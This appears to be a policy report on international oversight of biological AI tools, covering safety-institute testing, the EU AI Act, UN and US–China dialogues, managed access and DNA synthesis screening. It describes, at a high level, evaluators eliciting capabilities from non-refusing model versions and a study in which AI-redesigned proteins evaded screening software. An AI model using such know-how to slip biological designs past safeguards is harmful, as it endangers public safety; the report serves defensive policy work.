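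Those were all language models. In October 2024, the American institute took a small step towards specialised tools by asking the public how developers should assess the safety of chemical and biological models, but this was well short of a testing programme.

The network's newest product is guidance for third-party evaluators, organisations that test other people's models. Members finished it around their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper logs. Members plan to work on agents next. Singapore's institute has written about testing a whole AI system in realistic conditions, which is the right approach for a language model that operates a protein-design tool.

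The French institute's advice helps explain why the tools themselves have received so little attention. It recommends that evaluators with limited resources first ask what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. A test of a new chatbot usually informs the company's decision about whether to release it and with what safeguards, but a test of a university's genome model may not inform anyone's decision. The institutes would have a much better reason to test these models if governments first decided who would act on a bad score.

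### How a dangerous-capability test works

A dangerous-capability test tries to establish whether a model would make a harmful task substantially easier. For a language model, evaluators usually work in roughly this order:

1. They describe a path to harm and pick a step that people find difficult.
2. Specialists write tasks that represent the step, with answers they can mark, and record how well human experts do.
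3. Evaluators try to get the model's best performance by improving the instructions, giving it software and allowing several attempts. They often use a version that doesn't refuse requests.
4. They score the answers, read transcripts to look for mistakes in the test, and estimate how much of the result could be chance.
5. They compare the score with the experts' results or a threshold set in advance, and report to whoever must decide what to do.

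Evaluators call the third step elicitation. If they do it badly, a dangerous model looks safe. The network's members agree that elicitation is important and that evaluations need clear objectives and estimates of uncertainty. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that they have not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the capability could lead to real harm. Evaluations in biology seem to need one, because a high score for predicting how proteins bind may only mean that the model is good at finding drugs.

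A protein or genome model can't answer questions about a laboratory procedure, so it needs a different kind of test. Evaluators can compare its predictions with laboratory measurements that its developers never used in training. They must also account for what a user could add, which for an open-weight model includes further training on data the developer left out.

Measurements are hard to get because finding out whether a model can design a more dangerous virus would require making the virus. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, written by a group that included Chinese and American experts, advises against laboratory checks that could create something dangerous and suggests safe proxy experiments. Evaluators could use a harmless virus as a stand-in, as the novice trial did. They would then have to argue that a model's success with one virus is evidence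 of how it would do with another, and for genome models that is still largely guesswork.

### Why the tests are difficult to share

The network's members agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, which is ordinary scientific practice for most subjects. But publishing a good test about biological weapons would help people trying to make them, because the questions show which steps specialists consider hard and the marking guide contains the answers.

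Publishing test questions also makes the test unreliable. Developers collect training data from the internet, so the questions may end up in a model's training data, and its score is then a poor measure of its ability. The Canadian institute therefore recommends openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, with "selective disclosure" of the rest. Evaluators would withhold hazardous data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and the techniques they used to get around a model's safeguards.

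Test results can be sensitive too, so RAND's Global Risk Index doesn't name its finalists. A bad score for a hosted model is less of a problem, because the developer can fix the model or restrict access before anyone publishes the result.

A Japanese university might have a genome model that a Canadian institute wants to examine with a secret test. If Canada sends the test to Japan, the questions are in two places and Canada depends on Japanese security. If Japan sends the weights to Canada, the university risks losing its most valuable property. Staff at either institute may need security clearances that the other country doesn't recognise, and parts of the test might need an export licence. The least bad arrangement is probably to run the test on a secure computer where neither side can copy the other's files. Canada could then give the other members a short finding and share the details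 only with a second institute that checks its work.

That arrangement suits a few governments that already exchange intelligence. It is harder in a network of ten that includes countries with very different security rules, and would be nearly impossible if China joined. Members could still share the general method, harmless practice questions and a common scale for reporting results. A small institute could use these to test low-risk tools and understand another institute's findings, but it would have to take the most serious findings partly on trust.

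Of the six oversight functions, the network could perform model testing and some scientific assessment. It covers 35 countries, including the EU's 27 member states, but not China, India, Israel or Russia. Its guidance is not binding, and the American and British institutes have no general legal power to make a developer hand over a model. They rely on voluntary agreements with the large companies. A small academic group has less to gain from such an agreement and may never have heard of the institutes.

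### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Commission's AI Office, which represents the EU in the network, can legally require AI developers to cooperate, while the American and British institutes rely on voluntary cooperation. Its powers come from the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act's rules on models apply to general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

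Companies that offer these models in the EU must document them, summarise their training data and have a policy on copyright. Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risks from the most advanced capabilities that could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computational operations. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation, for instance after an alert from the independent scientific panel that advises it. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

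#### Biological risk in the code of practice

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess for a systemic-risk model. One is that the model could help cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident, either by making it much easier for more people to develop or use such weapons or by increasing the harm those people could do. The other three are loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

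A signatory has to work out how the harm could happen, test the model and judge the result against criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the signatory must add safeguards or hold back the release. It reports all this to the AI Office and normally brings in independent evaluators. If an incident involving the model leads to a death, the signatory must send a first report within 10 days of learning of the connection.

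This gives biological AI tools an indirect place in European oversight. If a chatbot can operate a protein-design program, a realistic test of the chatbot should include the program. The chatbot's developer would then learn something about their combined risk and would have a duty to act, but the laboratory that built the program would have no duty to change it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to them, and a company that doesn't follow the code must show in some other way that it complies.

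#### What the Commission can demand

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can require documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or order a recall. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

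A provider that breaks the rules, ignores a request or refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

Together these powers cover setting rules, testing models and checking compliance. They bind private companies directly, including foreign companies that offer a model in Europe. They work best on hosted models, because a recall can't remove copies that have already been downloaded.

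In 2025 the AI Office also invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, including one part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The contractors' methods could be useful for specialised biological tools too, if the Office had a legal reason to apply them.

#### Why a small biological model may fall outside

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. They exclude a model that does only a narrow job, such as forecasting the weather, even if its training used more operations than that.

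| Model | Computation used in training | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A leading chatbot | Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | General-purpose with systemic risk |
| Evo 2, the genome model | About 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Arguable, but probably not general-purpose |
| A university's model of one family of viral proteins | Usually below 10<sup>23</sup> | Not general-purpose |

Evo 2 used about twenty times the guidelines' threshold for computation, but it generates DNA. A lawyer could still argue that it counts as general, because the Act's preamble says that models with at least a billion parameters should be considered general if they learn from a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which the right answers come from the data itself. Evo 2 meets both conditions. But it works only with biological sequences, and the guidelines' examples suggest that the Commission would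 consider that too narrow. The guidelines aren't binding, so the courts would make the final decision.

Evo 2 was trained with only a fifth of the compute that creates a presumption of systemic risk, so even if it counted as general-purpose, the safety duties would apply only if the Commission designated it. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it could not designate the protein model in the last row, however dangerous that model might be.

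The EU AI Act doesn't apply to models developed and put into use solely for scientific research and development, or to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also may not apply to a university that posts its model weights for free, since that may not count as placing them on the market. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI cover uses such as hiring and policing, but not protein design.

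The European Commission could close a small part of the gap without new legislation by adding biological sequences to the kinds of output listed in its guidelines. The largest genome models would then clearly be candidates for designation. But small models trained on the most sensitive data would still fall below the computing threshold. To cover those, the EU would have to amend the AI Act and define the models by what they can do, which requires tests that hardly anyone has developed yet.

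### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The EU's rules don't cover developers that never offer their models in Europe. Almost every country belongs to the UN, but its AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, only advise and discuss. The General Assembly created both in August 2025.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General chose them from an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against. American officials considered the panel an overreach, and President Trump has since repeated the general objection. Speaking in Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to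 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI.)

The panel summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It must produce an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it, and it can write shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its members don't test models and can't demand data from developers. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss that report and AI governance in general. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, with the panel's first report due in time for the Geneva meeting. The co-chairs write a non-binding summary.

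The founding resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI and lists subjects such as safety, human rights, open models and help for poorer countries. It doesn't single out or exclude biology, so the panel could study how many biological tools have safeguards, how well those safeguards work and whether a private group could misuse an open-weight model. It could not investigate whether a government was using the same model in a weapons programme.

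That boundary is awkward but workable, because a genome model has the same capabilities whether a hospital or an army uses it. The panel could describe those capabilities and leave the military question to the Biological Weapons Convention. Like the OPCW's advisers, it could take up a subject without waiting for every government to agree. The *International AI Safety Report*, a separate project by independent experts, has already shown that a general report on AI can cover specialised biological tools.

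A brief by the panel would be most useful to countries without their own AI institute. Few of them have specialists who can judge claims that a new protein model is dangerous or harmless. American scientists can serve on the panel, but the US administration voted against it and is therefore unlikely to base rules on its findings.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States is more willing to discuss AI directly with China. The two governments planned to hold their first official talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term in mid-September 2026, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other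 of national security incidents involving AI. Export controls weren't on the agenda for the AI talks.

Later that week Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington, and the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue, in statements quoted by ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither quoted passage mentions biology.

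In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. It is unclear whether officials also held the dialogue's planned November session in Shenzhen.

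The planned US-China AI incident channel could be useful in biology, but it would first need a definition of an incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly imagined cyberattacks, such as an agent breaking into foreign websites or an accident that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and each would probably need technical staff to handle this.

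Biological tools would test every part of a system in which companies report AI incidents to their governments and governments pass serious ones on to each other. If a Chinese company hosting a protein-design model noticed alarming requests from an American customer, the warning would reach American police only if the company reported the requests to the Chinese government and the government judged them serious enough to pass on. An early warning could let police find the customer before anything reached a laboratory. If the customer had downloaded the model, the company would not see the requests and could not report them. The publication of a dangerous open-weight model might not count as an incident, since nothing would have gone wrong yet.

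Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The criticism is fair, especially for biology, where even countries with strong AI institutes have little experience testing specialised tools. Competition will also limit what each side reveals. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips.

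The dialogue could support some scientific assessment and help with an investigation. It excludes every other country that produces biological tools, and the governments have announced no obligations for developers. It may still accomplish something the network can't, because China takes part. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

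### A ready agenda on biology

If the two governments want to add biology to their talks, they can start from an existing set of proposals. INHR, an organisation with a branch in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, run an unofficial dialogue on military AI among experts from China, the United States and about a dozen other countries. In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand, the United States, Geneva and Shanghai, and online.

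The group's 20 recommendations cover general-purpose models and highly capable biological ones, and concentrate on harm that could spread around the world. Several would fill gaps in the bodies described above:

- Governments should develop the ability to test both kinds of model, and should test combinations of models, robots and other tools as well as single models.
- Developers of biological models could assess the risks before they begin development.
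- Governments should consider limiting open access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.
- Each government should name an official technical contact for other governments on AI and biology.
- Members of the Biological Weapons Convention should consider a mechanism for scientific advice on AI.

The proposed contact office is modest and probably the most useful proposal for the US–China channel, which might otherwise connect two foreign ministries without involving anyone who understands protein models. Assessing models before development is more ambitious. It would identify risky projects while their designers could still change the training data, but at that stage the designers can only estimate the model's capabilities.

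Fifteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. This shows that specialists in both countries can agree on a fairly detailed text, though their governments might not. The participants acted as individuals and may not all share every view in the document, and CNAS doesn't endorse such texts as an institution. The wording is also cautious. On open models, for example, the recommendation is that governments "consider under what circumstances" regulation might be appropriate, which leaves the main disagreement unresolved.

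In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith calls for the United States and China to cooperate more. He argues that both governments have an interest in common standards because open-weight biological models belong to no state and endanger all of them. He proposes that the United States build an intelligence service for biological threats, monitor online forums for people collaborating on harmful models, and leave room to exchange some of what it learns with China.

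His case for a shared interest is convincing when the danger is a terrorist group, but weaker when each government suspects the other of a weapons programme, because a warning about a model also reveals what the sender's analysts are looking for and how well they can test it. American and Chinese officials could more safely begin with evaluations of harmless viruses, such as those that infect bacteria. They could compare methods and check whether they get the same result from the same open-weight model, without giving each other a list of dangerous models.

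## Non-governmental bodies, managed access and DNA synthesis screening

Organisations with no legal authority do much of the practical work on controlling biological AI tools. NTI has written detailed guidance on who should have access to risky tools, and DNA suppliers have screened orders for about twenty years, mostly without being legally required to. Such organisations can write a standard in months, and some control something that users need, such as grants, servers or the DNA itself.

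### The AIxBio Global Forum

In 2024 NTI brought together more than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers for the first meeting of what is now the AIxBio Global Forum. ("AIxBio" means the overlap of AI and biology.) The project's web page, *AIxBio Global Forum*, lists 19 members. They include staff of Google DeepMind, the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience and Tianjin University, and researchers from India, Jordan, Nigeria and Singapore. One member works for a British government research agency, but none works for a ministry. Officials may still take part, because the page includes only people who wanted to be listed.

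Two technical working groups prepare material for the full Forum. One works on safeguards for biological design tools, and the other on identifying new capabilities and assessing their risks. Teran, an NTI consultant, reports that more than 50 experts attended their first meetings. In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, launched a third group on how to evaluate AI systems for dangerous biological capabilities. According to NTI, the group's experts come from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. Chinese participation matters because the network of government testing institutes has no Chinese member.

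The new group wants testers to be more exact about what their results mean. NTI (2026) separates tests of a model, of a complete system, of its safeguards and of how much AI improves a person's performance, and adds that none of these measures biological risk directly. Without such distinctions, two institutes could appear to disagree about a model when one had tested it without safeguards and the other with them.

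The Forum has so far produced a statement and some reports. More than 35 experts backed the 2025 statement, which asked governments, companies, scientists and funders to act, according to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. NTI took the statement to a side event, announced in *A Call to Action* (2025), at that year's Biological Weapons Convention talks in Geneva. The Forum also publishes regular surveys of new capabilities. The spring 2026 edition found that progress in protein design was steady and incremental, and that coding agents were making computational biology easier.

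NTI's 2024 plan, *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, compared several organisational forms and set a goal of making the Forum an independent entity with its own staff within two to three years, or by 2027. In August 2026 the Forum was still an NTI project. Under the plan, the Forum could take money from philanthropies or governments, and its leaders were supposed to protect it from undue influence by any one funder. The Forum's page names no funder, so outsiders can't easily judge how well that protection works.

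### Managed access, step by step

NTI's managed access framework of January 2026 is much more concrete. Carter and Butchello based it on interviews with 15 experts and on six cases in which organisations had restricted, or considered restricting, access to biological data or tools. A developer following it would rate the tool, choose a form of access, check the users and then monitor their use.

To rate a tool, the developer places it in one of the eight categories of the Global Risk Index and judges how much it could contribute to the kinds of misuse listed for that category. The rating can be higher if the tool was trained on new experimental data that nobody else has, produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or applies to a wide range of organisms. The rating determines who gets access to the tool.

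| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | A model that predicts whether a protein will bind to another molecule | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 (low) | A general model of many proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3 (medium) | A model that redesigns a common gene therapy virus and is unlikely to work on others | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
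| 4 (high) | A model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

If a developer hosts a tool above level 1, the checks on it drop by one level, because the developer keeps control of the model and can see what users ask it to do. This gives developers a reason to host tools they would otherwise have to guard closely.

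A model's rating can also change after release, because laboratory validation can raise it. The level 2 example fairly describes Evo 2 when it first came out, but Hie's team has since used the model to help design viruses that work. If that moves Evo 2 to level 3, the new rating won't affect copies people have already downloaded.

The checks on users get stricter as the risk rises. In the lightest checks, software confirms an email address or phone number and the developer looks for a link to a relevant institution. Where users also need a reason for access, the developer calls them or checks an identity document, and looks for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. For a full model at level 4, the developer also verifies the project through grant documents, the institution's oversight or a colleague who knows the plans. DNA suppliers often ask for more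 when a customer orders a risky sequence, including a signature from the institution's biosafety officer.

Carter and Butchello want licences at levels 3 and 4 to forbid users who receive the full model from passing it on. A licence works only if people respect it, so for the most sensitive models, a developer could let users work with the weights on a protected server that blocks downloads.

Monitoring a hosted tool can be simple. If requests suddenly increase, or a user asks a general-purpose tool about a dangerous pathogen, the host could question the user or refuse the request. Some of the people consulted suggested linking monitoring to law enforcement in serious cases. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many of these methods are underdeveloped, and they give no figures on how often monitoring would catch misuse or inconvenience legitimate scientists.

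Companies already use parts of this scheme, often for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3 but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Small academic groups would find this harder because they would have to pay for hosting, legal advice and staff to check users, and because standard licences for biological AI tools don't yet exist. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms. Yassif writes that NTI will next define the risk tiers more clearly and help develop a platform to demonstrate the idea.

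### CEPI's pandemic preparedness engine

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a foundation that funds vaccine development with public and private money, is designing managed access into its Pandemic Preparedness Engine. The system is meant to help deliver a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat. Its AI agents would bring together data and tools for every stage, from tracking a pathogen to designing a vaccine and preparing documents for regulators.

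In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen describe a tiered system in which users who want riskier data or tools go through stricter checks. The system would also protect patients' records, company secrets and data that countries share under international agreements. CEPI also plans cybersecurity measures, safeguards inside the models and possibly a separate AI agent to watch for misuse. CEPI has asked RAND to identify how someone could misuse the engine, so that it can decide which safeguards matter most.

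CEPI has more leverage than NTI because it signs contracts. Users who need the engine's full range will have legal agreements with CEPI or its partners, and those agreements can include security conditions. A university would have to accept these terms to get full use of the engine, whereas it can ignore NTI's paper without consequence. CEPI's conditions will cover only the engine and its users.

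Technical development has only just begun, so nobody yet knows whether the checks will be quick enough. If an outbreak started in a country whose laboratory had never used the engine, and CEPI took two weeks to verify the laboratory, 14 of the 100 days would be lost. CEPI could avoid much of that delay by approving laboratories in advance, and Carter and Olsen want it to define the criteria for every level beforehand.

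CEPI is a good example of an international funder taking up managed access. Its doing so is not independent support for NTI's framework, however, because Sarah Carter co-wrote the framework and is also CEPI's biosecurity consultant.

### Who counts as a legitimate user

Under NTI's framework, the developer or the hosting platform decides who is legitimate. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the usual signs of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions, particularly over newer and poorer ones in the Global South. Software may flag a scientist at a two-year-old institute simply for having a personal email address and few publications. The framework lets such users offer a reasonable explanation in place of the usual signs, and one of the experts interviewed wanted a person to consider each case. Human review is fairer to these users but costs more, and a small developer may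 find it easier to refuse them access.

Participants at a workshop that CEPI and WHO's African office held in Nairobi in March 2026 said that decisions about trusted users should depend on local circumstances and that governance should be representative and transparent. CEPI is still working out what that governance will look like. NTI recommends clear and consistent criteria but does not propose an appeal for users whom a platform turns away. Letting those users appeal to someone outside the platform, with a short deadline, would improve fairness more than further wording about equity.

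Managed access can also help poorer laboratories. A free download does little for a group without powerful computers or the expertise to run the model, whereas a hosted tool provides the computing and a simpler interface. It helps only if the service is free or cheap and its users trust the host. Some of the people Carter and Butchello consulted doubted that foreign scientists would join a platform run by the US government. One said scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

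None of this applies to models that are already public, because copies will stay in circulation. Yassif accepts that the same is true of data and wants to manage the large datasets that scientists have yet to produce, as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would. Managed access will therefore add protection only as new models become clearly better than the public ones. Eight of the 13 tools that the Global Risk Index marked Red were already fully open, and for those the best remaining control is on the DNA that a user needs to order.

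### How a supplier checks an order

A supplier that screens its orders does roughly the following:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a match of concern, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use.
3. The supplier fills, delays or refuses the order.
4. It reports an order that looks illegitimate and keeps a record.

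The 2024 American framework contained all of these duties, according to a summary for suppliers by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). It also directed suppliers to state publicly or to their customers that they complied, and to protect their computer systems. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, describes official guidance that extends the checks to people who later receive a risky sequence from the original customer. The guidance also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a supplier.

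The main industry body is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, the head of a member company, calls the protocol useful but "largely an honor system", because companies have agreed on how to behave and only asked one another to comply. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer, which is why companies like his are asking for regulation.

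The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent foundation in Geneva that NTI helped to create, tries to make screening cheaper. Its Common Mechanism is open-source software that any supplier can use to check sequences. Its Global DNA Synthesis Map covers more than fifty sets of national and other rules, which helps companies that sell abroad see what each country expects. IBBIS showed both to diplomats at the Biological Weapons Convention's talks in August 2026. UNIDIR reports that speakers there thought such tools could help countries carry out Article IV, which requires them to prevent biological weapons at home. A country with few specialists could recommend the free software to its suppliers without developing its own.

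The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2 in 2024. This standard covers the production and quality of synthetic genes and includes requirements for screening. Governments give it more weight than a company protocol because ISO's members are national standards bodies, but it is voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends that American rules align with ISO standards, which would make it easier for a foreign supplier to satisfy several governments at once.

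### When a design isn't on the list

List-based screening checks whether a sequence resembles one on the list. But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. An AI tool can therefore produce a protein that may work like a known one even though its sequence doesn't resemble any on the list.

Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2025, in which screening software missed some AI-redesigned protein sequences in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies had written and distributed fixes before the study came out. Microsoft and IBBIS then put the study's sensitive data and tools behind tiered access, so readers must go through checks to get them.

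On average, the updated software still missed about 3 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work, and newer tools will produce more that it misses. A longer-term answer is to judge a sequence by what it does rather than what it resembles. The US government had planned to make this change to its screening standard on 13 October 2026, but eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. The difficulty is partly scientific, because predicting what an unfamiliar protein does is one of the hard problems that biological AI tools are meant to solve. Screening companies will therefore need good access to those tools.

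NTI is working on a standard for information that would accompany an AI-designed sequence and help the supplier understand what the sequence is meant to do. This would mostly speed up orders from honest customers, since the supplier would still have to decide whether to believe the description. Staff could then spend more time on orders that come without an explanation.

Screening software also needs regular updates, which someone has to pay for. The Hindustan Times article suggests that India could provide them as an affordable service for laboratories across the Global South. That would suit small suppliers that can't afford their own specialists, though they would depend on a foreign company for a security check.

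### Where screening is becoming compulsory

In 2024, the US government introduced a framework that made DNA synthesis screening a condition of research grants. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

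NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers by posing as a difficult customer, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers' own statements. New benchtop synthesisers must not run a job that verified software hasn't approved. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years over a violation, which can also count against their whole institution.

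These penalties are serious, but they don't apply to laboratories that take no federal money, and suppliers who serve only private customers can continue as before. Citing *Science*, 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that specialists welcomed the policy but saw other limits. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it stops at the US border and leaves out benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy these machines back but don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

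Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would have the Commerce Department require every supplier of synthetic genes to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a narrower bill. NTI wants lawmakers to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the new Congress, with NIST testing screening software against AI-designed sequences.

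The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June asking for compulsory screening of DNA synthesis orders, along with leaders of DNA synthesis companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories also want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace an order, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. AI companies have an interest in supporting screening because it imposes costs on DNA suppliers but not on model training.

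Other governments have also proposed or adopted screening measures. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026). Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes similar efforts there and in New Zealand. California has a law on where its public universities buy synthetic genes, listed in the center's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and a pending state bill would cover suppliers.

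About 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The article proposes screening as a subject for the US–China AI talks because it is narrow, fairly easy to verify and places little burden on AI developers. Hopkins sees another way to reach foreign companies, which is to allow American customers to buy only from certified suppliers. A foreign company that wants their business would then have to screen, whatever its own government requires. This should work well on large exporters but have little effect on suppliers that sell only at home.

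### Speed, donors and accountability

Non-governmental bodies work best on problems that are technical and urgent. Screening companies distributed incomplete fixes for the flaw reported in the 2025 study before the public knew about it. Under the draft rules for the Biological Weapons Convention's science mechanism, experts might take 22 months just to report on a new model. The Forum can also put a DNA supplier, an AI company and a Chinese biosafety researcher in one working group without asking 190 governments to approve the membership.

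The same bodies depend on a few donors. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropy, paid for NTI's managed access framework, works with CEPI on the engine's safeguards and has a representative in the Forum. Its 2030 targets for the field include having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and having 90 percent correctly identify worrying sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

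These are sensible goals, and there is no sign that Sentinel has distorted anyone's findings. But the field may have too few independent critics. When the same philanthropy funds the people who design a safeguard and the people who adopt it, outsiders can't infer much from their agreement. A change in Sentinel's priorities could also leave several projects short of money at once, which matters because screening software gets worse every year it isn't updated.

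A more immediate weakness is that uptake is voluntary. Even if Sentinel met its first target, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen properly, probably including those least interested in screening. Developers of biological AI tools are much further behind, since hardly any of their tools have safeguards.

The Forum and the platforms are only weakly accountable to governments, which cannot vote on the Forum's membership or overturn a platform's decision to refuse one of their scientists. Governments are also free to ignore the Forum's recommendations. NTI warned in its 2024 plan that IBBIS might have limited reach without official ties to the United Nations. A country that had no part in writing an access rule may see it as another foreign restriction, especially if its scientists fail the checks more often than others.

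### From voluntary standard to law

Defenders of this approach reply that voluntary standards can become law once people have shown they work. DNA screening is their best example. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists first made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and private organisations began looking for ways to prevent misuse. Screening software for voluntary use followed in the mid-2000s, then government guidance, and eventually conditions on federal funding. By the time officials wrote binding rules, companies had years of experience to draw on.

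The history supports the reply, but it also shows that the process is slow. American screening rules with real penalties will take full effect about 25 years after the event that prompted them, and they don't cover privately funded buyers. Developers may release several generations of genome models in far less time.

Suppliers also had a commercial reason to want a law, since it would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. Developers of biological AI tools face similar competition, because a group that restricts its model may lose users to one that doesn't. But most of these developers are academics, whose careers benefit from open release, and few of them have asked for regulation.

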